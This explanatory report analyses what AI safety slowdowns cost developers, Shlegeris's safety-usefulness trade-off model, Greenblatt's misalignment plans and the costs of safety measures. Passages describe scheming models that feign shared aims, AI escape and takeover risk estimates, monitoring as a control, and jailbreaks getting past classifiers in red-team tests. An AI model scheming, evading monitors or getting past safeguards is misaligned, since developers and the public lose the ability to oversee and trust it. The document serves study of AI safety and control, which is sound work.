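Mark Chen, an OpenAI research executive, said in MIT Technology Review that the company had moved 5–10% of its compute to safety. No outsider has confirmed the figure. The cost of the move depends on how OpenAI had been using that compute and on whether the percentage applies to all of its compute or only to its research compute.

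Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute allows a rough estimate of the slowdown. Suppose Chen's percentage refers to all of OpenAI's compute, and the full amount came from capability research, which had half the total. Capability research's share would fall from 50% to 40–45%, slowing it by 5–11%. After six months, OpenAI would be 9 to 19 days behind where it would have been, about as much as it would lose from a complete two-week halt. If Chen's percentage refers only to research compute, the slowdown would be 2.5–5%.

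So a lasting shift of compute to safety research could easily cost a developer more than a widely reported pause, even if the shift gets little attention. The cost to OpenAI therefore depends partly on whether it keeps the compute in safety research after its training runs restart.

Daily Sabah, citing Amodei, reports that Anthropic reassigned "dozens" of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving "over 100 more" as of November. These may include the roughly 150 product engineers that Axios had reported earlier, so adding the figures together could count some people twice. The cost is whatever these employees would otherwise have built, not their salaries, which Anthropic would have paid anyway. Only Anthropic's managers can estimate that cost.

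Security measures can also slow down the people who stay in capability research. Amodei describes highly restricted computing clusters that make Anthropic's model designs harder to steal. Developers also need to supervise embedded evaluators to protect trade secrets. thezvi finds this "expensive and annoying" for the companies and thinks it's why evaluators haven't received the full access they were promised.

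Slowdowns may have some positive effects on staffing. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. thezvi suspects that some candidates cite such practices to improve their chances of being hired. But a developer can also lose staff by going too fast. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives. If a slowdown keeps a few researchers like him, or attracts a few more, that makes up for part of the developer's loss.

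### Customers' reactions

The September pledges unsettled some startups that buy from the two companies, as Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. A startup that builds its product on another company's model often plans on that model improving, and it may worry that the model its rival uses will improve sooner.

Uneasy customers didn't necessarily cancel their contracts, though, and they had no obvious alternative. OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised to slow down, so switching between them wouldn't have helped. Google and Meta had reported similar incidents in their own models, which makes them less attractive to a customer worried about sudden restrictions.

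Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is little help in estimating what slowing down has cost, because the quarter ended 18 days after Amodei's first essay. Fourth-quarter figures will be more useful, although new models and price changes will also affect them.

Not every customer wants the newest model. *Same Song, New Ticker* is by a daily user of AI coding agents who went back to Claude Opus 4.5 within weeks of the release of Opus 4.6, complaining that the newer model had stopped following instructions. This is only one customer, but a delay doesn't reduce sales to people who would have kept the old model anyway.

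### Investors and the share price

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the second essay and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI. The share price can't show that investors thought the delay cost nothing, or that they liked it.

One problem is that MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. Tech Trenches reports a rise of about 7% in the morning, and Actualno, citing CNBC, reports 5%, probably also before the close. More than half of the day's gain therefore seems to have come later, as the funds' deadline approached. This is consistent with index buying, but other traders may have had their own reasons to buy, and the shares had been volatile since their first day of trading.

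Investors also already knew about a delay. The prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed that Anthropic had "recently" decided to put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights. Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay that Amodei announced five weeks later, which seems right. If so, the offer price already reflected most of it, and the share price on 30 November could respond only to new information, including a proposed law that shareholders might well welcome because it would bind Anthropic's rivals.

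The most basic problem is that the delay's effect on the stock price would be too small to detect. The larger loss in the earlier invented example, $1.5 billion, is 0.1% of Anthropic's value at the offer price. Even if all of Anthropic's profits arrived six weeks late, the loss would be a little over 1% of that value. The stock moved by 15.9% in a day, so its price would be nearly useless as a measure of the delay's cost even if MSCI had chosen another date.

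Larger estimates are guesses. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* describes a hypothetical in which Anthropic's safety researchers find a serious problem when the company is two months ahead of its rivals. Anthropic's safety policy, as the post describes it, would require the company to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone. The post's guess is that this would cost "perhaps $2 billion/day of valuation".

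Over two months, that comes to about $120 billion. A two-month delay to all of Anthropic's profits would cost $25–33 billion at a 10% discount rate, so the guess makes sense only if investors also expect Anthropic to lose business to rivals permanently. They might expect that if Anthropic used up its entire lead. The imagined halt is much more drastic than anything Anthropic did in 2026.

OpenAI hasn't listed its shares yet, so it has no share price to study.

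### Whether the pauses were costly

Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's delay may have hardly hurt the company. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see pretraining begin, and Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides what counts as exempt safety research rather than capability research, and Amodei's essay doesn't provide for anyone to check which jobs used the new model.

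The prospectus is some evidence against the strongest version of this argument. A false statement there could lead to legal action, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something. The length of the delay due to safety is less certain, because training runs can also slip for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or an unfinished experiment. A developer could honestly describe a six-week delay as being for safety even if the run would have started two weeks late anyway, in which case safety would account for only four of those weeks.

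Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic's warnings about AI tend to coincide with product launches and fundraising. The first pacing essay came ten days before Opus 5.5, and the second eleven days after the stock market listing. Alberto mentions a similar interpretation of the September essay as marketing. If the essays bring in customers or investors, the slowdown costs Anthropic less on balance. But Anthropic releases models so often that almost any essay would fall near a launch, and Tech Trenches admits it can't prove anyone planned the timing.

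The draft bill that Anthropic was promoting to US legislators in October is more telling. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Such a bill would rarely have slowed any developer, whereas the law that Amodei proposed six weeks later would slow every frontier developer after each new model. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may be asking for more in public than it expects to get. Its position on an actual bill will be better evidence of the cost it is willing to bear.

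Anthropic's claim that six weeks is substantial is plausible for its next model but weak for its current business. A developer that is only two or three months ahead could lose much of its lead in that time. But Anthropic's 2026 products came out, its research continued and its listing raised $81 billion. Holding back Mythos probably hurt Anthropic more, because it lasted longer and affected a finished model that customers wanted. OpenAI's September pause could turn out to hurt OpenAI more than either slowdown hurt Anthropic. It covered evaluation and tool use as well as training, and its effect depends on how long it lasted and how much of OpenAI's own research relied on the paused models.

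### Data for a better estimate

A real estimate would start with the training schedule from before the decision to delay and the chips' delivery dates, which would distinguish a safety delay from an ordinary one. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and might have been able to verify such a schedule. Embedded evaluators could do this routinely, but the public might still have to trust a summary, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its review.

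Records of what the reserved chips did during the delay would come next. The cost of those six weeks depends heavily on whether the chips served customers, ran small experiments or sat idle. Anthropic must already keep such records to run its shared pool of compute.

For revenue, the most useful data would be sales forecasts from before and after the decision, and the reasons customers gave for leaving or buying less. Mythos offers a decent test because some customers had access months before the rest. Anthropic could compare how the two groups' spending changed, but it would need to account for the early customers not being a random sample.

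The lost lead is harder to measure. ChinaTalk's Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Public rankings include only models that outsiders can test, and a developer's best model may be unreleased. Evaluators with access to several developers' internal models could give them the same tests on the same dates and publish the gaps in months, without revealing anything else about the models.

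The 14-day rule could provide the missing figure for how much a new model speeds up research. Anthropic's safety researchers will get each new model two weeks before its capability researchers do. Comparing how each group's output changes would give a first estimate, but a crude one because the groups do different work. Anthropic would learn more by having a few randomly chosen capability teams wait an extra week and comparing their progress with that of the other capability teams.

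## When the cost is measured by the developer's own preferences

A developer may be trying to protect more than profit. Its leaders may want to influence how governments regulate AI, or to keep their country ahead of another. They may also believe that AI will be safer if their company stays in front, and so expect a slowdown to reduce safety as well as profit. Such a developer might refuse a delay that would barely affect sales, or accept one that costs billions.

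In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, models a developer's choice between the safety of an AI deployment and its usefulness. Usefulness means how well the deployment serves the developer's goals, as judged by the developer. The developer's safety budget is the most usefulness it will give up for safety.

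### Three definitions of usefulness

Shlegeris gives three definitions of usefulness, and he pairs two of them with a definition of safety.

The first counts only catastrophes. Safety, $s$, is the probability that misaligned actions by the developer's own AI don't cause one, and usefulness, $u$, is the probability that other people don't cause one. A delay usually raises $s$ by lowering action risk, but it may lower $u$ by raising inaction risk. If the two kinds of catastrophe are independent, the probability of avoiding both is $su$. For example, if $s$ is 80% and $u$ is 90%, that probability is 72%. A delay that raises $s$ to 84% is then worthwhile as long as $u$ stays above about 86%.

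The second definition, effective serial speed, is how fast the developer progresses towards its goals compared with how fast it would if it ignored action risk completely. Shlegeris gives the example of a measure that sets the developer back as much as slowing all its staff and compute by 20%. At 80% speed, a year's work takes 15 months. If rivals keep going at full speed, a developer with a three-month lead would lose it over those 15 months, just as it would if it stopped completely for three months.

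A measure that takes up 20% of research compute but no staff time would cost less than this. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the measure would slow research by about 11%.

Developers want speed because it helps them achieve other goals. A developer that measures usefulness by its own preferences still has to work out how going slower changes the risk, which requires something like Gan's model or Fudenberg and Koh's.

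The third definition comes from research on AI control, which tries to limit the damage a model can do even if it is working against its developer. A model is scheming if it pretends to share the developer's aims while pursuing others. Safety is the expected value of the deployment if the model is scheming, and usefulness is the expected value if it isn't. Control researchers approximate safety by the probability that a scheming model causes a catastrophe, because that danger would outweigh anything useful the model did.

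If $p$ is the probability that the model is scheming, the expected value of the deployment is

$$pS + (1-p)U,$$

where $S$ and $U$ are its values in the two cases. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a monitoring system lowers the probability that a scheming model causes one from 40% to 20%. If the model isn't scheming, the monitoring just costs one unit. The developer gains $20p$ from the monitoring and loses $1-p$, so it should use the system if $p$ is above 1/21, or about 5%.

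A developer that doesn't know whether $p$ is 1% or 20% can't tell whether this monitoring is worth having. Shlegeris points out that evidence about scheming therefore improves the trade-off. A developer with good evidence can accept more inaction risk when scheming is likely and avoid giving up usefulness unnecessarily when it isn't.

### Why the budget is limited

Shlegeris describes two kinds of developer with a limited safety budget. He considers both from the viewpoint of an employee or outsider who wants the developer to be safer and is deciding what to do.

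The "rushed reasonable developer" has exactly the same values and beliefs as this safety advocate, but outside pressure forces it to keep building and deploying AI. For example, it may have a competitor a year behind and think that letting the competitor catch up would be disastrous.

In the other setting, "limited political will", the developer cares less about the risks in question than the advocate does. It may think misalignment is unlikely, or put more weight on commercial success or a national lead. Usefulness then means whatever the developer's decisions aim at, and safety means what the advocate wants. These overlap somewhat, since neither the developer nor the advocate wants AI to take over the world.

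The advocate also needs some influence over this second developer. Shlegeris's clearest example is employees who could threaten to quit. To keep them, the developer agrees to policy changes up to a fixed total cost, and the employees choose the changes. They are well placed to choose because they know what is practical and can see whether the developer makes the changes.

Both developers end up with the measures that remove the most risk per unit of cost. The rushed reasonable developer chooses them because it wants to be safe. If its current measure removes one percentage point of risk for a unit of usefulness, and another would remove two, it can switch and become safer without giving up any more usefulness. The less concerned developer has no such preference, but the employees would make the same switch on its behalf. They use their own estimates of the risk and the developer's view of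 the costs, so their best requests are for measures that they think are important and the developer hardly minds.

This reasoning holds only if the person choosing the measures shares the advocate's view of safety, so it can fail when the pressure comes from regulators or the public.

### Better safety technology and a larger safety budget

An advocate can make a developer safer by improving safety technology, which gives the developer more safety for the same loss of usefulness. An advocate can also raise the developer's safety budget, which is how much usefulness it will give up for safety. After a small increase, the developer might adopt a few more safety measures, while a large one might lead it not to train or deploy a model whose risks it can't reduce.

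The rushed reasonable developer can give up more for safety when the pressure eases. Shlegeris argues that capability research can have this effect. If each further gain in capability matters less to the developer than the one before, a more powerful developer can give up more for safety. He expects the effect to be weaker in practice because advances spread to rivals through products, new hires, casual conversations and hacking. The race models are a similar reason for doubt. In them, a leader can give up more for safety when its lead is longer, but an advance that rivals soon copy doesn't lengthen the lead for long.

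If a developer shares the advocate's values but thinks the danger is smaller, evidence is the main way to raise its safety budget. Shlegeris likes this approach partly because the developer will be grateful if it works. But he expects evidence about misalignment to stay confusing enough that developers can dismiss some of it. If the disagreement is about values, evidence won't settle it, and the advocate may do better by getting more of the company's valuable employees to join the bargaining.

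A reader of Shlegeris's post objected that it makes no sense to ask a perfectly reasonable developer for a larger budget. On the first definition of usefulness, a catastrophe is equally bad whether the developer's AI or someone else's causes it. The advocate should therefore want to minimize total risk, and a developer with the same values has already found the balance that does so. Giving up more usefulness for safety would raise inaction risk by more than it lowered action risk. Such a developer needs better technology to reduce the total further.

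The objection seems right. A rushed reasonable developer can usefully increase its budget if its lead grows or the evidence changes, but an advocate gains nothing by simply pushing for a larger one.

The same reader explained that it still makes sense to ask real developers for more because they aren't perfectly reasonable and currently create too much action risk compared with the inaction risk they prevent. If a developer cared slightly more about catastrophes of every kind, most of the improvement would come from making its own AI safer. This could reverse later if a developer insisted on keeping people in charge of work that its AI could do more safely. The advocate would then want it to hand over that work sooner.

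Better technology doesn't guarantee safer AI either. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer systems. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every relevant company and government about it, but several years later the systems companies deploy are as risky as before.

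This could happen if a developer fixes the risk it will tolerate, rather than the usefulness it will give up. When the same level of safety requires giving up less usefulness, the developer keeps its risk the same and gets the whole benefit as extra usefulness, for instance by building more capable models sooner. Gan's racing developers do some of this when safety research improves.

Shlegeris now seems to think that budgets are a bigger obstacle than technology. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) quotes him as saying that he used to expect that addressing misalignment would require very deep insights, but now sees a list of about 40 measures, none of which seem that hard, that would probably deal with much of the problem. He has also become far more pessimistic about how many of them developers have the time or appetite to adopt. The head of a think tank that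 lobbies policymakers wrote the essay and admits to an interest in its conclusion that the field needs more advocacy.

### Choosing among measures that come in fixed sizes

In an invented example, a developer can choose from three measures:

- A costs 1 unit of usefulness and leaves 80% of the original risk.
- B costs 3 units and leaves 70%.
- C costs 8 units and leaves 50%.

Their effects multiply, so A and B together leave 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the risk.

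A removes 20 percentage points of risk per unit of cost, B removes 10 and C removes 6.25. If a developer with a budget of 8 chooses measures in this order, it will take A and B. It then has 4 units left, which isn't enough for C, and 56% of the risk remains. It would have done better to take only C, which leaves 50%.

The ranking fails because the developer can't adopt only part of C. Suppose it could adopt half of C for 4 units, and that half left 71% of the risk, so that both halves together left 50%. Adding half of C to A and B would then leave only 40% of the risk. Ranking by ratio works well when the developer can adopt measures in any amount.

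The table shows the best choice for each budget and the result of working down the ranking until adding the next measure would exceed the budget.

| Safety budget | Best choice | Risk left | Risk left if the developer follows the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | B | 70% | 80% |
| 4–7 | A and B | 56% | 56% |
| 8 | C | 50% | 56% |
| 9–10 | A and C | 40% | 56% |
| 11 | B and C | 35% | 56% |
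| 12 | A, B and C | 28% | 28% |

Raising the budget from 8 to 9 lets the developer combine A and C, which lowers the remaining risk from 50% to 40%. A developer with a budget of 8 could also combine them if better technology cut the cost of C from 8 to 7 or made A free. Cutting the cost of B from 3 to 2 wouldn't help, because B and C together would still cost 10.

Raising the budget from 4 to 7 doesn't help either. An advocate could spend years persuading a developer to give up more and see no reduction in risk until the budget is large enough for the next measure.

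The example assumes a firm limit on cost, which suits a developer that makes concessions to its staff. A rushed reasonable developer has no firm limit. It weighs the cost against the remaining risk. If it would give up $W$ units of usefulness to remove all of the risk, it chooses the measures that minimise

$$\text{cost} + W \times \text{share of risk left}.$$

At a $W$ of 20, the developer picks A and B. Once $W$ passes about 29, it picks all three, and its total cost jumps from 4 units to 12. It never picks C alone, because a developer willing to accept C's cost of 8 units would also accept A's cost of 1. So two such developers could take the risk almost equally seriously and still behave very differently, if only one of them is past the point where a large measure becomes worthwhile.

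A long pause often resembles C. A pause can be any length, but some of the work that justifies it is worth little until it is finished. If a developer needs six weeks to secure a computing cluster against thieves, pausing for only three may leave the model's weights almost as easy to steal. Pauses will also tend to rank low on risk removed per unit of cost because they delay so much other work. A developer that works down its list from the top may therefore spend its whole budget on small measures and never consider a pause, even when the pause would have removed more risk than all of them combined.

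Employees who bargain with a developer could make the same mistake by accepting the small concessions first. If they win A and B, they have used up half of a budget of 8 and can't get C unless they offer to give something back.

A pause is still not the right choice for every developer. C exceeds a budget of 7, so a developer with that budget does best with the two small measures. The developer needs to compare whole packages of measures. Three measures give only eight possible packages, while the 40 on Shlegeris's list would give about a trillion. Even then, the developer can easily check whether the most effective single measure that fits its budget is more effective than all the measures the ranking selects combined.

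The multiplication is also a simplification. If A and B catch the same kind of misbehaviour, B will remove less than 30% of the risk that remains after A. But a pause might make the other measures more effective, because staff would have time to set them up properly.

### Ten people with 3% of the compute

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes how much caution to expect from different developers. The most careful would make a safety case, a documented argument that its AI is safe enough to use. Shlegeris takes this to mean aiming for less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if a model tries fairly hard to get around the safety measures. He doubts that developers will meet this standard while competing. The rushed reasonable developer takes much larger risks. A rushed unreasonable developer is also bad at safety work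 and unwilling to put much effort into it. The most extreme case is a country fighting for its existence whose leaders don't mind whether they lose to the enemy or to AI.

The ten people in the title work for a rushed unreasonable developer. They are very worried about misalignment, while the company as a whole occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously. Staff are fairly free to start their own projects, so the ten can introduce safety measures as long as leaving them alone is easier for the company than firing them.

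This puts two limits on the safety team. It has little compute (Shlegeris sometimes imagines about 3% of the company's total), and it can't make anyone else's job harder, or the company will undo whatever the team has introduced. So Shlegeris favours techniques that are complicated only for the safety team and simple for everyone else.

Both limits may be tighter than he suggests. One commenter first estimates that ten people would get 1% of the compute, because they would be about 1% of a company with 1,000 researchers. He then lowers his estimate to about 0.3%, since the company would see their work as less useful than other research, but he thinks they could still do useful safety work with that much.

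He is more worried about the other limit, and says there are "approximately zero useful things" that leave everyone's work undisturbed. Even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. The best exception he can think of is checking records of the company's internal AI use after the fact, which would disrupt people only a little. Another commenter warns that a company might keep its teams so separate that the ten couldn't find out what needs monitoring.

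OpenAI and Anthropic both gave figures for safety compute in 2026 that look larger than 3%. But "safety" can include preventing misuse and training models to follow instructions, so we can't tell from either figure how much compute went to work on misalignment.

Shlegeris still thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce a company's risk. If the company is the clear leader, he suggests that more responsible developers behind it should perhaps focus on safety research those ten people could use, rather than on the risks from their own AI. If it is one of several equals, the ten should focus on preventing a catastrophe at their own company and leave general safety research to others.

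In the invented example, people in this position have a budget of perhaps 1 or 2. That is enough to get A, which leaves 80% of the risk, but not enough to get the company to pause.

### Counting the budget in months of lead

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, measures the budget in time. The plans differ in how much political will they need and how much lead time they provide for safety work. There is also a Plan E, in which almost nobody makes an effort.

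| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading developer | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a developer | A limited share of compute |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Lead time suits the definition of usefulness as speed, because a developer can use it up either by pausing or by going slower. Suppose a developer has a six-month lead and wants to keep one month in reserve. Running at 80% speed for ten months uses two months of the lead, which leaves three months for a pause. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would use between 15% and 70% of the lead in Plan C.

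How long a developer will delay for safety depends on both its lead and how much of that lead it is willing to give up. A developer that is nine months ahead but will accept only a two-week delay will use only two weeks of its lead. One that is willing to wait a year but is two months ahead can wait only two months before a rival overtakes it. Evidence and pressure from staff can make the first developer more willing to wait, while the second needs a longer lead or a rule that applies to all developers.

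Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. He put Plan D at about 45%, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. In 2026 he raised his Plan A estimate to about 19% and left Plan D unchanged, so moving from D to A would remove about 58% of the risk instead of 84%. These are one forecaster's judgments, and the change within a year suggests how uncertain they are. They also don't show the value of a month of delay, because the plans differ in much more than time.

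*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a scenario whose authors include Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, reuses the letters for choices that a US president might face around 2029. Kokotajlo explains them in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under Plan D, developers race as fast as they can. Under Plan C, the US "burns the lead" with modest rules that slow its developers by no more than a few months, so they still beat China's. Plan B adds attempts to hold China back, possibly through sabotage. Plan A is a verified agreement with China that delays superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Plan S shuts development down.

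Kokotajlo thinks a few months probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment. He expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. If he is right, lead time has thresholds like the ones in the invented example, and going from two months to four may matter much less than going from four months to several years. He puts the probability of a total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A. The authors put the chance that the world follows Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%.

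*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises advice that Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have also drafted for a developer under Plan C. They assume that a responsible developer is 1 to 12 months ahead and willing to slow down for several months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. They advise it to use most of its lead on a single pause, which by default begins when its AIs are capable enough to be handed both AI research and safety research. They also advise it to save a little of the lead for after the handover, when the AIs will still have safety work to do.

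This is a late pause, whereas Gan's baseline favours an early one. Greenblatt and Larsen would wait because more capable AIs can do more safety research in each month of the pause, which is also partly why Gan's best starting date can move later. A developer that can pause for only a few months therefore has to guess how much its future models will help with that research. Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of their plan, because a few months is too little time.

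The head of the think tank criticises the plans for treating political will as fixed, when people could work to increase it. Labelling the plans with letters does encourage readers to ask which world developers are in and then do the best that its budget allows. But a developer can move gradually from one plan to another. The essay argues that each increase in political will along the way brings a worthwhile improvement, although the thresholds in the example suggest that some increases would achieve much more than others.

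### Asking for larger sacrifices

In Redwood Research's post on the trade-off model, Shlegeris writes that since he wrote *Ten people on the inside*, he has become less keen on relying on a few insiders with techniques that require little from the company. He is now relatively more interested in pushing companies to make bigger trade-offs to reduce risk.

One reason is that he worries about his own habits of thought. When he and Greenblatt began working on AI control, they spent a lot of time imagining themselves in the position of a rushed reasonable developer. He thinks this was healthy, because staff at AI companies often complain that safety researchers suggest impractical things, and the exercise taught the two of them to look for better trade-offs. But he suspects it also led him to think too much about what people with little influence can do, and too little about how to bring about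 major changes in how developers handle dangerous AI.

Greenblatt similarly says that Plan A isn't likely to happen but that "pushing for something like this seems worthwhile" (quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*). He adds that even a partial or badly executed version would do some good.

Shlegeris still thinks that a few people introducing measures that place little burden on developers could account for an important part of the reduction in misalignment risk, and that researchers should avoid designing extremely expensive or inconvenient techniques. The change is in how much effort should go to each approach, which depends on how far a developer's budget can move. Someone who expects it to stay at 2 should look for more measures like A, while someone who thinks it could reach 9 has good reason to argue for C.

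## Which safety measures reduce risk most for their cost

Unlike the invented measures A, B and C, real safety measures don't have both a known cost and a known effect. Researchers have measured some of the costs well, such as the extra compute needed to block dangerous requests. Nobody has observed how much any measure lowers the probability of a catastrophe, so researchers mostly rely on indirect evidence, such as how often testers get past a safeguard or how a model scores on an honesty test.

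The measures also address different risks. Some make it harder for people to misuse a model. Others make the model less likely to act against its developer, or help the developer notice when it does. Two measures are much easier to compare when they address the same risk.

### Misuse classifiers

Misuse classifiers can block dangerous answers as well as dangerous requests. Developers also train models to refuse such requests, but people find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Universal jailbreaks are the most worrying because they work on most of the dangerous questions in a field. Building a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need reliable help with nearly all of them.

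*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first design. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model generates example conversations from it. One classifier learns from these examples to check requests. Another learns to score answers as they are written and can stop one midway.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype model guarded by classifiers and offered rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, none got it to answer all ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than a later version meant for customers, which Anthropic tested with automated attacks instead. The later version refused more than 95% of those attacks, compared with 14%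 without classifiers. Its classifiers added 23.7% to inference compute and raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that someone found one universal jailbreak for the first generation of classifiers in a bug bounty.

The 2026 successor saves compute by reusing calculations that the model makes anyway. As a model writes, it produces a large set of internal numbers at each step. A linear probe, which is a simple formula fitted to those numbers, can flag suspicious conversations with almost no extra compute. Only the flagged conversations, about 5.5% of the total, go to a separate classifier that scores each answer together with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares this system with the first design and two intermediate ones.

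| System | Compute, relative to the first design | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Customer requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for requests and answers together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious jailbreak here is one that gets answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

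The best-known figures for the new system make the improvement look larger than it was. It uses a fortieth of the compute of the 150% system, but that system used more compute than the first design. Compared with the first design, the saving is about 29-fold. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first design refused 0.073% in the newer comparison, so the drop from the first design is about a third.

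The saving is still large. If the first classifier design added 23.7% to inference compute, the new one would add about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%. Anthropic spent at most $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. Running the first design on all of that traffic would have cost up to about $570 million, and running the new one, at 1%, up to about $24 million. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It includes justified refusals, so the share of harmless requests refused could be lower.

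The new system is clearly cheaper than the first design but only probably safer. Testers made 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious jailbreak. At the first design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The test questions and rewards also changed between rounds.

Even a perfect result would be only a proxy for real risk, because an attacker who got the answers would still need materials and skill, and one who was blocked might find the answers elsewhere. But the testers were trying hard to get past the safeguards for money, so this proxy is closer to the real danger than most.

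### Filtering knowledge out of the training data

Classifiers stop a model from sharing dangerous knowledge that it still has. A developer can instead remove the relevant text before pretraining, so that the model never gains that knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, then used a small language model to choose which ones to remove. This filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost roughly $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour. Filtering the same text for a larger model would take the same amount of compute, so it would be an even smaller share of the compute used for training.

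O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological weapons, and no better than chance on one version of the test. They observed no loss in unrelated subjects. The questions cover harmless facts that people working on such weapons would also need, so a low score shows that a model lacks this knowledge, not that it is unable to help. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

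A filtered model can still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. Filtering also gives limited protection once a model's weights are public, because anyone can then fine-tune it (train it further on new material). The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of such training, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards did. However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 for someone with suitable data.

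Maiwald and colleagues found something similar in experiments with models trained on proteins instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. Both the effect and the cost of restoring the lost ability grew with the size of the model, but restoring it cost only $47–79 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

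Filtering is more useful to a developer that keeps its weights secret than to one that publishes them. It also still offers some protection when a jailbreak gets past the classifiers, because the model can output less of the material that was filtered out.

A more precise filter can preserve more useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about 1/30.

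The token filter slightly reduced performance in biology but had no noticeable effect on less related subjects. It also made the model easier to train to refuse medical questions, whereas models with document filtering often refused harmless questions too. The loss in biology is probably the main cost to a developer, since biologists are also customers. The developer must also choose the filter before pretraining, and fixing a mistake later requires more training.

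All of these models were far smaller than frontier models. The filter's effect grew with model size in both Maiwald and colleagues' and Rathi and Radford's experiments, which is encouraging. But a frontier model might be better at working out what the filter removed.

### Performance lost to safety training

Safety training can make a model worse at other things. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) measured this in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers trained models first to reason and then to refuse harmful requests. The second step reduced harmful answers, but accuracy on reasoning tests fell by 15.16 points for one model and 14.64 for another. The researchers suspected that safety examples written by a similar model would lower accuracy less. But in one model, those examples also did less to reduce harmful answers.

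A loss of 15 points would be very expensive for a developer whose customers can switch to a rival, but it came from adding simple refusals at the end of training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several alternatives, including freezing the parameters most important for reasoning while the model learns to refuse. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) proposes choosing examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding the model for answers that pass automatic checks. Its measure counts any improvement in reasoning as a tax of zero, so it leaves out negative taxes like InstructGPT's.

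*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the methods tried so far reduce the tax but leave a slight loss. A careful developer today probably loses much less than 15 points, but the amount depends on the model and the training method, so developers can't all budget for the same figure.

### Keeping written reasoning readable

A reasoning model's written steps, called its chain of thought, may show that it plans to cheat or deceive. A developer can have a second model check these steps, but the check works only as long as the steps reflect how the first model reaches its decisions.

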